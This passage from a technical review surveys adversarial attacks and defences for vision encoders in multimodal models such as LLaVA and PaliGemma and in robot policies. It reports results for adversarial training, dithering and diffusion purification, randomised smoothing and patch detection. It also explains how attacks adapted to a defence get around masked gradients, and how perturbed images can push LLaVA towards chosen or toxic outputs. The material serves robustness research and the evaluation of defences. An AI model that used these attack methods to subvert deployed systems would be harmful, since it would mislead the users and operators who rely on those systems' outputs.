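The table gives LLaVA's average scores on two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. The attack has a budget of 8/255 and combines several runs, with later runs concentrating on the images for which earlier ones failed. The FARE encoder was fine-tuned at 4/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captioning, clean → attacked (CIDEr) | Question answering, clean → attacked (%) |
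|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 → 1.1 | 54.6 → 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 → 13.0 | 48.5 → 14.2 |
| ViT-B, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 → 7.3 | 36.6 → 10.1 |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 82.9 → 32.9 | 44.6 → 21.3 |
| AdvXL ViT-L without the ImageNet stage | 96.1 → 41.6 | 51.9 → 25.9 |

The AdvXL encoder in the last row beats FARE under attack by more than 28 CIDEr points in captioning and 11.7 percentage points in question answering, and it is also better on clean images. Both encoders use the ViT-L design, so size doesn't explain the gap. But AdvXL learned from far more attacked images, and LLaVA's language model trained with it from the start, whereas FARE replaces the original encoder in an already trained model.

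The paper concludes that adversarial training on images *and text* matters more than scale alone. Its comparisons don't establish this, because every encoder trained without text was also trained on much less data. The missing control is an encoder adversarially trained on a billion images without captions.

AdvXL's last stage, the short run on labelled ImageNet images, allows a cleaner comparison because the 2026 paper tests a ViT-H version with the stage and one without it. Under the same attack, the version without the stage scores 57.2 on COCO captions and answers 17.8% of TextVQA questions correctly, while the version with it scores 43.9 and answers 8.1% correctly. On clean images, TextVQA accuracy is 42.3% without the stage and 21.0% with it. So a stage that improves robust accuracy on ImageNet can reduce robustness on other tasks, as class labels did in the dual fine-tuning experiment.

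When attackers tried to force LLaVA to produce a particular caption with perturbations of size 8/255, they usually succeeded with FARE but not with the new encoder. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, LLaVA scored 77.1 with FARE, 83.4 with the new encoder and 86.4 with ordinary CLIP. The robust models were also less likely to produce toxic text when altered images accompanied harmful requests.

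#### Why training the language model isn't enough

The 2026 paper tested whether a multimodal model can keep a fragile encoder if the rest of the model is trained on attacked images. It ran three steps of PGD through the whole of LLaVA during instruction training, the stage in which the model learns to follow requests about images. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the result was worse than no defence. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, clean question answering fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and both scores under attack were zero.

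A plausible reason is that the language model can't recover information that the encoder has lost. Training in this stage updates only the connector and the language model by default, which leaves CLIP's weights fixed. If an attack can give a picture of a dog the embedding of a cat, the language model has to answer "dog" and "cat" to the same input, and it can adapt only by relying less on the image. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if CLIP's weights were updated too.

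With the robust ViT-L encoder, the same training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and the question-answering score from 25.9% to 30.2%, but lowered the clean scores by 4.0 and 2.5 points. Updating this encoder as well reduced the caption score under attack to 35.1, probably because the comparatively short training damaged features that AdvXL had learned from far more data.

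The paper also measured the cosine similarity between LLaVA's visual features for clean and attacked images, which was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with the adversarially trained encoder. Even at 0.95, the attack cuts the caption score from 92.1 to 43.5, which fits the earlier example of how small a change in features a head can tolerate.

In all of these tests, the output is text. It is still unknown whether AdvXL encoders would protect a segmentation or depth head, although testing this would require only frozen public encoders and linear heads.

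### Robust encoders and ordinary hard images

A defence can also make an encoder worse at handling difficult images that were not optimised to fool it. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including six CLIP encoders fine-tuned with FARE or TeCoA. They used natural photographs from ImageNet-A, images of objects with misleading words on or near them, and generated pictures of animals in odd circumstances, such as green dogs stretching in fog.

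On average, the robust CLIP models classified 34.2% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly and 31.6% of the photographs with misleading labels attached to objects. Ordinary CLIP did better on both, although the two kinds of model had similar accuracy on standard ImageNet images. Jia and colleagues also tested the models on segmentation and question answering, and concluded that robust CLIP does worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. SigLIP 2, which has no adversarial training, was the strongest overall.

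The averages cover models of different sizes and designs, so they don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. But the result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' tests, in which models lost clean accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, so damage to other abilities is least likely to show there.

Jia and colleagues didn't run optimised pixel attacks, so their study doesn't contradict the gains in the LLaVA tables. A robust encoder could be the better choice for a system that is likely to be attacked but the worse one for a system that mainly processes unusual photographs. Depth estimation is missing from this study too.

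### Protecting DINOv2 with a few secret tokens

Most of the evidence so far comes from CLIP. For the DINO line, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, propose a defence that leaves every weight of the encoder unchanged. They append ten learned vectors **r** to the image's own tokens and train them to maximise

$$\cos\big(f([\mathbf r,x]),\,f(x)\big)+\cos\big(f([\mathbf r,x_{\text{adv}}]),\,f(x)\big)$$

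As with FARE, the aim is for clean and attacked images to both get the original clean embedding. The smallest DINOv2 requires learning only 10 × 384 = 3,840 numbers, and training takes about 1,600 images. The table shows results without and with the tokens, for linear heads on ImageNet and ADE20k. The attacks are task-specific and have a budget of 8/255.

| DINOv2 model | Classification, clean (%) | Classification, attacked (%) | Segmentation, clean (mIoU) | Segmentation, attacked (mIoU) |
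|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 80.0 → 78.5 | 0.0 → 31.9 | 41.0 → 40.6 | 2.8 → 24.6 |
| B | 83.4 → 83.1 | 0.0 → 50.0 | 45.1 → 45.0 | 3.1 → 23.4 |
| L | 85.5 → 84.2 | 0.3 → 62.9 | 45.1 → 45.5 | 4.5 → 21.2 |
| G | 85.2 → 85.6 | 0.3 → 63.1 | 46.6 → 47.2 | 4.7 → 23.3 |

The defence protects both classification and segmentation with almost no loss of clean performance, but it doesn't protect them equally. Under attack, the largest model classifies about twice as many images correctly as the smallest, but the smallest has the best segmentation score. Anyone who tested only classification would conclude that the defence improves with model size.

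The larger problem is that the attacker doesn't know the tokens. Pulfer and colleagues call the attacks white-box because the attacker has all of DINOv2's weights, but they compute each attack on the undefended model and then test it on the defended one. The figures therefore measure how well the tokens stop attacks made with the publicly released model, which is a realistic threat, but not how the defended model performs against someone who has the tokens or a good approximation of them.

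Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train similar tokens, and training converges in under 200 steps. An obvious next test would be an attack computed on several of these imitation tokens. They also did not test depth estimation or retrieval.

### Moving a defence from one robot task to another

In robotics, the question is whether a defence learned while stacking objects also protects a robot that opens drawers. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies robot policies, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The attacker places an adversarial patch in the camera's view instead of changing every pixel slightly.

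Their method treats a defence as a difference between two sets of weights. They adversarially fine-tune the visual encoder of a policy for one group of tasks and subtract the old weights from the new ones:

$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{robust}}-\theta_i$$

They then add Δ to the encoder of a policy for other tasks, without adversarial training on those tasks. This works only if both encoders have the same architecture and started from the same weights.

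Averaging the updates from two groups of tasks produces a shorter update. For example, two updates of length 10 at right angles have an average of length 7.1. The real updates were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.09, and averaging reduced the length from 10.6 to 7.8. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale the average to the original length.

The table gives success rates in per cent for two groups of simulated tasks that were not used in the updates. The attacker uses a patch for each of the robot's two cameras. "Fixed" patches target the undefended policy, and "adapted" patches target the defended one.

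| Encoder | Goal tasks, fixed | Goal tasks, adapted | Long tasks, fixed | Long tasks, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 22.2 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Update from one group (Spatial) | 87.2 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
| Plain average of two updates | 76.6 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 28.6 |
| Rescaled average | 95.4 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial training on the target tasks | 96.2 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

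A defence borrowed from other tasks does nearly as well here as one trained for the target tasks, and it barely reduces clean performance. The adapted patches matter most on the long tasks, where they cut the success rate of the rescaled average from 79.4% to 46.6%, so testing without them would greatly overstate the defence's strength.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four tasks on a real robot arm, with 100 trials per task and condition. Printed patches lowered the average success rate from 68.0% to 20.3%. Updates taken from two other tasks raised it to 45.8%, compared with 48.5% for training on the target task itself. The patches were apparently not adapted to the defence, so an attacker who adapted them might lower the success rate further.

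The tasks in this study all involve robot manipulation, so they have much more in common than classification and depth estimation do. The defence also covers only the kind of attack the source policies were trained against. On the policy OpenVLA, updates learned from one type of patch raised success on the goal tasks from 0% to 59.2% against that type, but only to 2.0% against a patch designed to disrupt attention. Updates from a different training method, SARF, gave 72.4% against the first type and 71.8% against the second.

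## Can an attack be removed or detected when the image arrives?

Engineers who can't retrain an encoder can still change its input by placing a function *T* in front of it, so that the system computes *g*(*f*(*T*(*x*))) instead of *g*(*f*(*x*)). This requires no attacked training images and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. The same *T* also covers every head, including any added later. *T* is hard to design because it has to destroy the attacker's change but keep the details that the heads use, and counting objects or estimating depth may need finer details than naming the main object.

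### What each transformation destroys

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel by three brightness levels, up or down at random. A typical blur over 9 × 9 pixels shrinks that change to about 0.4 levels, because the ups and downs cancel. But if the attacker brightens a whole region by three levels, the blur leaves the change intact. Blur therefore removes fine-grained attacks, but it also removes thin objects, sharp edges and small print.

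JPEG compression describes each small block of the image as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. This barely reduces the encoder's performance on clean images, but it doesn't remove any part of the attack strong enough to survive the rounding.

Diffusion denoising adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model *d*:

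$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta_t),\qquad \hat{x}=d(x_t,t)$$

Here δ*ₜ* is Gaussian noise, and the step *t* sets its strength through α*ₜ*. The noise masks the attacker's small change, and the diffusion model reconstructs a plausible picture from what remains. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tested weak noise (*t* = 10) and strong noise (*t* = 396) on images before they reached DINOv2. With strong noise, the diffusion model has to invent much of the scene. In one example it removed a boat, and the segmentation map was empty.

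Floyd–Steinberg dithering is an old printing technique for imitating shades of grey with black dots. It goes through the pixels in order, rounds each one to the nearest of a few permitted levels, and passes the rounding error on to neighbours it hasn't reached yet. If the levels are 0, 127.5 and 255, plain rounding would turn every pixel in a grey area of brightness 100 into 127.5. Dithering turns about 78% of them into 127.5 and the rest into 0, so the average is still 100. Dithering scrambles the fine pattern of an attack and preserves the shading of the scene, but like blur, it also preserves any change to the average brightness of a region. If the attacker brightens the area to 103, about 81% of the pixels become 127.5 and the average stays at 103.

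### Results when the attacker ignores the defence

*Dithering Defense* compares these transformations on the smallest DINOv2 model with a perturbation budget of 3/255. The attacker has the encoder and head weights, but computes the change as if there were no defence. The table gives scores on clean images and under SIA, the attack whose changes best survive processing, though it isn't the most damaging on the undefended model. The dithering uses three levels per colour channel.

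| Defence | Classification (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth (RMSE; lower is better) | Retrieval (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89 → 0.39 | 79.3 → 21.3 | 0.55 → 4.11 | 84.5 → 0.6 |
| JPEG | 94.63 → 2.75 | 78.6 → 25.6 | 0.57 → 3.62 | 84.6 → 12.8 |
| Weak diffusion | 95.54 → 2.23 | 79.0 → 26.0 | 0.58 → 3.66 | 83.8 → 15.4 |
| Strong diffusion | 80.60 → 79.42 | 61.3 → 61.5 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 62.0 → 58.2 |
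| Blur | 90.83 → 69.72 | 71.2 → 57.5 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 82.1 → 75.1 |
| Dithering | 91.74 → 75.23 | 73.0 → 60.8 | 0.59 → 0.87 | 77.1 → 72.0 |
| Dithering and blur | 90.83 → 79.55 | 72.1 → 64.6 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 77.1 → 71.7 |

JPEG and weak diffusion preserve clean performance but hardly protect any task. They do much better under plain PGD, with 52.7% and 46.3% classification accuracy, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated the protection they offer. Strong diffusion gives nearly the same score with or without this attack, but only because the diffusion itself already does much of the damage. Using a larger encoder doesn't prevent that damage. Belousov and colleagues found that strong diffusion lowered clean classification accuracy by 14 points on all three DINOv2 sizes they tested, and raised the depth error of the largest by 57%.

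Dithering with blur matches strong diffusion in classification under attack and is ten points better on clean images. It also has the highest segmentation score under attack in the table. Most of the protection comes from blur, which alone raises classification accuracy under attack from 0.39% to 69.72%. Dithering adds another ten points. In retrieval, blur alone does better than the combination on both clean and attacked images.

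Accuracy depends heavily on the number of levels. Without blur, using 20 levels leaves the attack almost intact, with 0.66% accuracy, while using two levels gives only 27.5% accuracy on clean images. Error diffusion also helps, since plain rounding to three levels gives lower accuracy on both clean images (85.9%) and attacked ones (65.7%).

The attack on PaliGemma targets the SigLIP encoder. SPICE measures how well a caption agrees with human captions on the objects in an image, their attributes and their relations.

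| Defence | Captions (SPICE) | Yes-or-no questions (%) | Counting questions (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 → 5.8 | 95.9 → 71.0 | 72.7 → 32.4 | 77.1 → 32.7 |
| Strong diffusion | 15.2 → 15.0 | 82.5 → 82.3 | 43.1 → 42.7 | 50.9 → 50.4 |
| Blur | 18.8 → 16.5 | 91.0 → 87.9 | 56.9 → 52.1 | 66.9 → 61.5 |
| Dithering | 19.3 → 16.8 | 92.3 → 88.3 | 62.9 → 55.9 | 69.2 → 62.2 |
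| Dithering and blur | 18.7 → 16.6 | 90.9 → 88.0 | 56.8 → 52.1 | 66.9 → 61.7 |

Here dithering with blur performs almost the same as blur alone, and dithering without blur does slightly better than either. All these defences reduce PaliGemma's clean performance more than the DINOv2 classifier's. Dithering with blur lowers PaliGemma's clean caption score by a quarter and its score on counting questions by 16 points, which fits the loss of fine detail.

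Larger encoders seem to tolerate dithering better. With three levels and no blur, the retrieval score under SIA is 72.0 for DINOv2-S, 82.8 for DINOv2-B and 88.9 for DINOv2-L, which matches DINOv2-L's undefended score on clean images. This is one of the few results in which a larger encoder clearly does better under attack, but it covers only retrieval and attacks that don't take the defence into account.

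### How informed was the informed attacker?

*Dithering Defense* also tests an attacker who knows about the dithering. Ordinary gradients are useless to this attacker because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The paper therefore uses a straight-through estimator. The attack computes the loss on the rounded image but calculates the gradient as if rounding left each pixel unchanged, with a derivative of 1.

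The attacker can choose how many levels to simulate and whether to round at every step or at about half of them. Even the strongest of the ten SIA variants lowered classification accuracy for dithering with blur only from 79.55% to 77.33%. Segmentation fell from 64.6 to 63.2 mIoU and retrieval from 71.7 to 70.8. The depth error was 0.79, slightly lower than the 0.80 under the attack that ignored the defence.

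These small drops are weak evidence of resistance because the attack, as described, simulates the rounding but not the blur. The drops could come from this omission as easily as from the blur removing what remains of the attack, which is the paper's explanation. Blur is easy to simulate because it is a weighted average, so its gradient is exact and takes little compute. Including it would steer the attacker towards broad changes in brightness, which both dithering and blur let through. When the defence was dithering alone, which the attack did simulate, accuracy fell further, from 75.2% to 69.3% with three levels and from 55.4% to 45.9% with four.

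The results for the individual variants are more worrying. Here is the classification accuracy under each one when the defence was three-level dithering and blur.

| Levels the attacker simulates | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding at about half the steps (%) | 81.0 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Rounding at every step (%) | 89.9 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 79.0 |

Always rounding to three levels imitates the real defence most closely, but it produces the weakest attack. It leaves accuracy at 89.91%, ten points higher than an attack that ignores the defence and about one point lower than no attack. Knowing about a defence shouldn't make an attacker worse off, since the attacker can always ignore it. The gradient estimate is probably the cause of the weaker result.

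Plain rounding to three levels switches at brightness 63.75 and 191.25. A change of at most 3 brightness units can push a pixel across one of these thresholds only if the pixel starts close to it. About 5% of possible brightness values are close enough. The attack may therefore keep moving the pixels while the rounded image, on which it computes the loss, barely changes.

Constant rounding also left the *undefended* model at 91.61%, although the ordinary attack reduces it to 0.39%. The paper attributes this to constant rounding restricting the search too much. The 91.61% is a warning sign, but it isn't conclusive on its own, because an attack tailored to one defence can fail against a model without it, as in one of the diffusion results below. The 89.91% is stronger evidence because it comes from the defended model, where the tailored attack should have worked.

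The 77.33% is therefore an upper limit, because the attack that produced it has a visible fault. An obvious next test would use the actual error diffusion with a better estimate of its gradient, along with the exact gradient of the blur.

### Attacking through the diffusion model

Belousov and colleagues give the diffusion defence a harder test, in which the attacker adds noise to the current image, denoises it, and computes the gradient through both the denoiser and the encoder. The table compares this attack, run at the same noise strength as the defence, with ordinary PGD.

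| Task | Weak diffusion: PGD → attack through the denoiser | Strong diffusion: PGD → attack through the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (%) | 46.3 → 0.0 | 79.4 → 64.5 |
| Segmentation (mIoU) | 54.6 → 12.4 | 61.5 → 52.4 |
| Depth (RMSE; lower is better) | 1.4 → 6.1 | 0.8 → 1.1 |
| Retrieval (mAP) | 81.7 → 0.5 | 64.6 → 54.6 |

The weak defence fails on all four tasks. The strong one loses 15 points in classification, yet Belousov and colleagues describe it as effective against every attack they tried. The attack that did this damage left 93.3% of classifications correct on the undefended model. Its changes worked only on images that had gone through the denoiser, so an attack isn't necessarily weak just because it does little harm to the undefended model.

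The strong diffusion defence could do worse against a stronger attack, because PGD used only 50 steps and one random draw of noise per step. These figures also weaken a comparison in *Dithering Defense*, where dithering with blur beats strong diffusion in segmentation by 63.2 to 59.8 mIoU under an "informed" attack. The attacker in that comparison knew about dithering. When the attacker knows about diffusion instead, the diffusion defence drops to 52.4 mIoU, but nobody has yet tested dithering with blur against an attack fitted equally well to it.

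Researchers had met this problem before with DiffPure, a defence that removes the noise in dozens of small steps instead of one. *ADBM* (2024) reports that DiffPure's developers couldn't fit the full gradient of so many steps into memory, so they used an approximation that later work found to be flawed. Others then recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them, which gives the full gradient but takes longer. According to *ADBM*, they still ran too few attack steps or averaged over too few noise samples. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes such defences as particularly vulnerable once the attacker has accurate gradients.

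Two smaller tests show how much extra effort by the attacker can matter. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack through all nine steps of a diffusion defence, using 64 images that were initially classified correctly. After 100 iterations, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, though some of the errors come from the defence's own randomness. The attack took two days on two data-centre GPUs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) covers screenshots of web shops, which AI agents use to navigate. Continuing the attack to 180 iterations lowered the accuracy of one diffusion defence by 2.5 points and that of another by 15. The second figure is uncertain because the test used only 20 pages, and its interval runs from 2.5 to 30 points.

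### Random noise and the attacker's gradient

A defender can also add random noise to the image without removing it afterwards. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tests this on LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. Under attack, the noise raised captioning and question-answering scores from near zero to about the level of adversarially trained encoders, and it barely changed scores on clean images. Warning the model in the text prompt that the image might be altered helped very little.

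According to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, an attack moves the image into an unstable region, so noise tends to push its features back towards those of the clean image. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean images' features rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

Much of the testing uses an attacker who has LLaVA's weights but doesn't know about the noise. The gains also held against an attacker who averaged the loss over several noisy copies of the image. But the paper warns that the gains don't extend to an attacker with full knowledge who adapts to the defence, and it recommends noise only where the attacker doesn't know what happens to the image at test time.

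Averaging over noise is the natural reply to a random defence. The attacker has to choose one change δ before the system draws its noise ξ. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, express the greatest average increase in the loss, for small changes, as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\langle g_\xi,\delta\rangle=\varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_\xi\, g_\xi\big\|_1$$

where *g*_ξ is the gradient under one draw of noise. Suppose one pixel's gradient is +0.6, −0.5, +0.4 and −0.3 under four equally likely draws. An attacker who knew the draw in advance could gain 0.45 × ε on average by moving that pixel. An attacker who doesn't know gains only 0.05 × ε, because the directions nearly cancel.

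The attacker also has to estimate the average gradient from a limited number of draws, *K*. The expected squared error of the estimate is *V*/*K*, where *V* is the variance of the gradient across draws. If *V* is 100 times the squared length of the average gradient, the expected squared error is 20 times that squared length with five draws and 3.3 times with 30. The attacker therefore needs more computation to find a good attack direction through the noise, but the direction still exists.

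Ye and colleagues built a defence on this effect. They took a small network already adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, froze it, and added small trainable units before its activation functions. They trained only those units against attacks under random noise. Afterwards, gradients under different draws of the noise were almost at right angles, with an average absolute cosine of 0.02, compared with 0.43 when they only added noise to the original network.

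The defence weakened as the attacker averaged over more random draws. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 74.90% with five draws, 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30. Much of the protection depends on the defence's noise, since the same weights classified 70.0% of images correctly under the AutoAttack set with the noise on but only 37.4% with it off. When an edge-preserving smoothing filter was added, accuracy under PGD fell only from 80.49% to 79.67% as the draws rose from five to 30.

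The full system, with only about six million parameters, reaches 76.1% under AutoAttack, above the 73.71% of RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ye and colleagues used a reduced set of attacks suited to random models. They tested only classification of small images. Adding noise without the trained units lowered their robust network's accuracy under attack from 47.0% to 39.0%. Noise alone did help LLaVA, whose encoder was not robust to begin with.

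### What randomised smoothing guarantees

All the scores so far are upper limits. Randomised smoothing provides a lower limit. It makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. If a diffusion model first denoises each noisy copy, an ordinary frozen encoder can supply the votes.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and one class would win a share *p* of all possible votes. If the attacker adds δ, the noisy copies of the attacked image still overlap heavily with those of the clean one. The class's share is then at least

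$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which it does whenever

$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This holds for every possible attack within that distance, whatever the attacker knows. But the distance is only 0.32 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 3/255 moves it by about 4.6, which is 14 times as far. Covering that distance with the same *p* would take noise with a standard deviation of about 3.6, several times the range from black to white.

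The system also has to estimate *p* from a finite number of votes. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label and the defender accepts a 0.1% risk of a false guarantee, the highest *p* the defender can assume is 0.933. At the same noise level, this limits the distance to 0.37 and requires 100 passes through the encoder.

#### Tasks without a single label

Belousov and colleagues point out that the original work on smoothing with diffusion models considered only classification. Their own tests on other tasks measure resistance only to particular attacks. The procedure they describe denoises one noisy copy of the image and does not take a vote over many copies, so it provides no guarantee.

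The inequality above does apply to any yes-or-no property of the output, which determines what it can offer each task.

- In segmentation, every pixel can have its own vote. A 512 × 512 map has 262,144 pixels, so a 0.1% risk for each would allow about 262 false guarantees per image, and the defender needs a much stricter limit. Where the vote is close, as it may be along the edges of objects, there is little or no guarantee.
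- In depth estimation, the system can report the median of the noisy estimates. If the attacker moves the image by half of σ, the new median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the estimates for the clean image. This is a useful bound only if those estimates agree closely.
- In retrieval, the same bound applies to the similarity score between the query and each database image.
- In captioning, the exact wording may differ between noisy copies, so no sentence may win a majority. The vote can instead concern a simpler property, such as whether the caption mentions a dog.

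A guarantee for all linear heads at once is also possible in principle. If the system scales every embedding to length 1 and averages the embeddings of the noisy copies, an attack can move the true average by at most

$$2\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right)$$

A head like the one in the previous section's example tolerates a movement of 0.2. At σ = 0.25, this bound protects it against changes of up to 0.06, a fifth of the distance that the vote covered. The guarantee no longer depends on the task, but engineers would have to train their heads on averaged embeddings.

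### Detecting an attack with another sensor

A detector only has to flag that something is wrong with the image, without restoring it, so that the system can stop or request another picture. One approach applies the transformations above and compares the system's answers before and after. Another checks the encoder's output against a measurement that the attacker can't alter.

Robots have such a measurement because sensors in their joints record the arm's position. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) uses these sensors to detect adversarial patches in the camera's view. The method needs no attacked examples and no retraining.

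1. From the joint positions, the shape of the arm and the camera's calibration, compute which image patches should show the robot.
2. From clean recordings, learn how the encoder's patch tokens are distributed on the robot and on the background.
3. For each new frame, score how much more each token resembles the robot than the background, and turn the scores into weights π*ₖ* that add up to one.
4. Measure how far those weights lie from the expected robot region *R*, and raise an alarm if the distance is too large.

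$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k \min_{j\in R}\|p_k-p_j\|^2}$$

*pₖ* is the position of patch *k*. If 90% of the weight is on the robot and 10% is on an adversarial patch ten units away, *D* is √(0.1 × 100), or about 3.2. On a clean frame, *D* should be close to zero.

On the robot policy OpenVLA, the consistency check distinguished attacked frames from clean ones with an average AUC between 0.974 and 0.999, depending on the attack. Its advantage over detectors that use only the image was largest when the attacker inserted a picture of another robot arm. Its AUC there was 0.974, compared with 0.781 for the best rival, probably because a natural-looking arm lacks the odd texture that the rivals rely on. On a second policy, π0, a rival based on unusual features did slightly better than the consistency check against ordinary patches.

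After an alarm, the system hides the most suspicious image patches from the encoder's attention until *D* falls below the threshold. The attacks cut OpenVLA's success rate to 10% or less in every group of simulated tasks, and the defence raised it to between 40% and 75%. Without an attack, OpenVLA succeeded 53% to 78% of the time, and the defence changed that by at most three percentage points, so false alarms did little harm. On a real robot arm, one adversarial patch reduced successes from 19 of 20 trials to 5. In 20 further trials under attack, the detector caught every attack and the robot completed its task in 16.

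Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker the detector's formula and added *D* to the attack's objective. With a small weight on *D*, the patch still did harm but was detected. As the weight increased, the patch became harder to detect but eventually did no more damage than a patch of random noise. They tested only one type of patch on one group of tasks, so a different attack could still evade the detector.

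The method works only against attacks that disturb the robot's own appearance in the encoder's features. Patches that work across many tasks do this, but an attacker who targets a single task could leave the arm's features intact and make the policy reach for the wrong object. The method also needs a second sensor to compare with the encoder, which a photo classifier or a chatbot usually lacks.

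## What evidence would show that a defence works across tasks?

A published robust accuracy is an upper limit, and later tests have often lowered it to near zero. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that failed when researchers re-examined them. Most of those defences protected only classification. A defended encoder needs the same scrutiny with every task head, including heads its developer has never seen.

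### How a defence can hide its weakness

PGD works only if the gradient points towards harmful changes to the input. A defence can stop the gradient from pointing towards these changes without removing them, which is called gradient masking. PGD then fails, and the defence looks robust until someone searches for the changes in another way.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking.

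- A step such as rounding or JPEG compression has no useful derivative, so the gradient is missing or wrong.
- The defence makes random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice is misleading for the next.
- The defence runs a network many times in a row, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes along the way.

They also list five symptoms. None of them should occur if the attack is working properly.

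- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Some images survive an attack with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The easiest way to check an attack is to remove its limit, because an attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace the whole picture. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballots, reports that one network still got 16% of images right at a budget of 255/255. The attack had failed, so its results at smaller budgets could not be trusted either.

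A defence without these five symptoms may still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to treating the symptoms as a conclusive test, because the list misses some cases. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in a fully differentiable model, so a smooth design does not rule out masking either.

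### Getting around masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues developed or adapted a remedy for each cause. For a preprocessing step *T* that has no useful derivative but leaves the image looking much the same, they use the straight-through estimator, as the attack on dithering later did:

$$\nabla_x\, L\big(g(f(T(x)))\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_z\, L\big(g(f(z))\big)\Big|_{z=T(x)}$$

The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. The attack should still compute the loss with the real *T*, because using the approximation for both the loss and the gradient made the attack much weaker or useless in their tests.

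If a defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it runs a long chain of computation, the attacker can sometimes search over a different variable, such as the input of an image generator whose outputs the defence leaves unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues tried these remedies on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's paper claimed white-box robustness but gave no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove the claims made for them. The table gives some of the results.

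| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack (%) | After re-examination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| Best of five image transformations | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans the image) | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |

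Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Combining it with adversarial training gave 30% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone gave 47%. The network that used the encoding had trained against a weak attack designed for it and never learned to resist a strong one.

The paper that introduced random resizing and padding dismissed an attack covering many of the possible random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging over a sample of those choices was enough to defeat the defence.

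### AutoAttack

PGD can fail because of its settings, even without a deliberate defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many inflated robustness scores to PGD's fixed step size and its usual cross-entropy loss.

The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the classifier gives less probability to the wrong classes. Suppose the right class scores 20 points higher than the runner-up. The runner-up's probability is then about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the classifier's answers, but it lowers the runner-up's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too.

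Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides the lead by the distance between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

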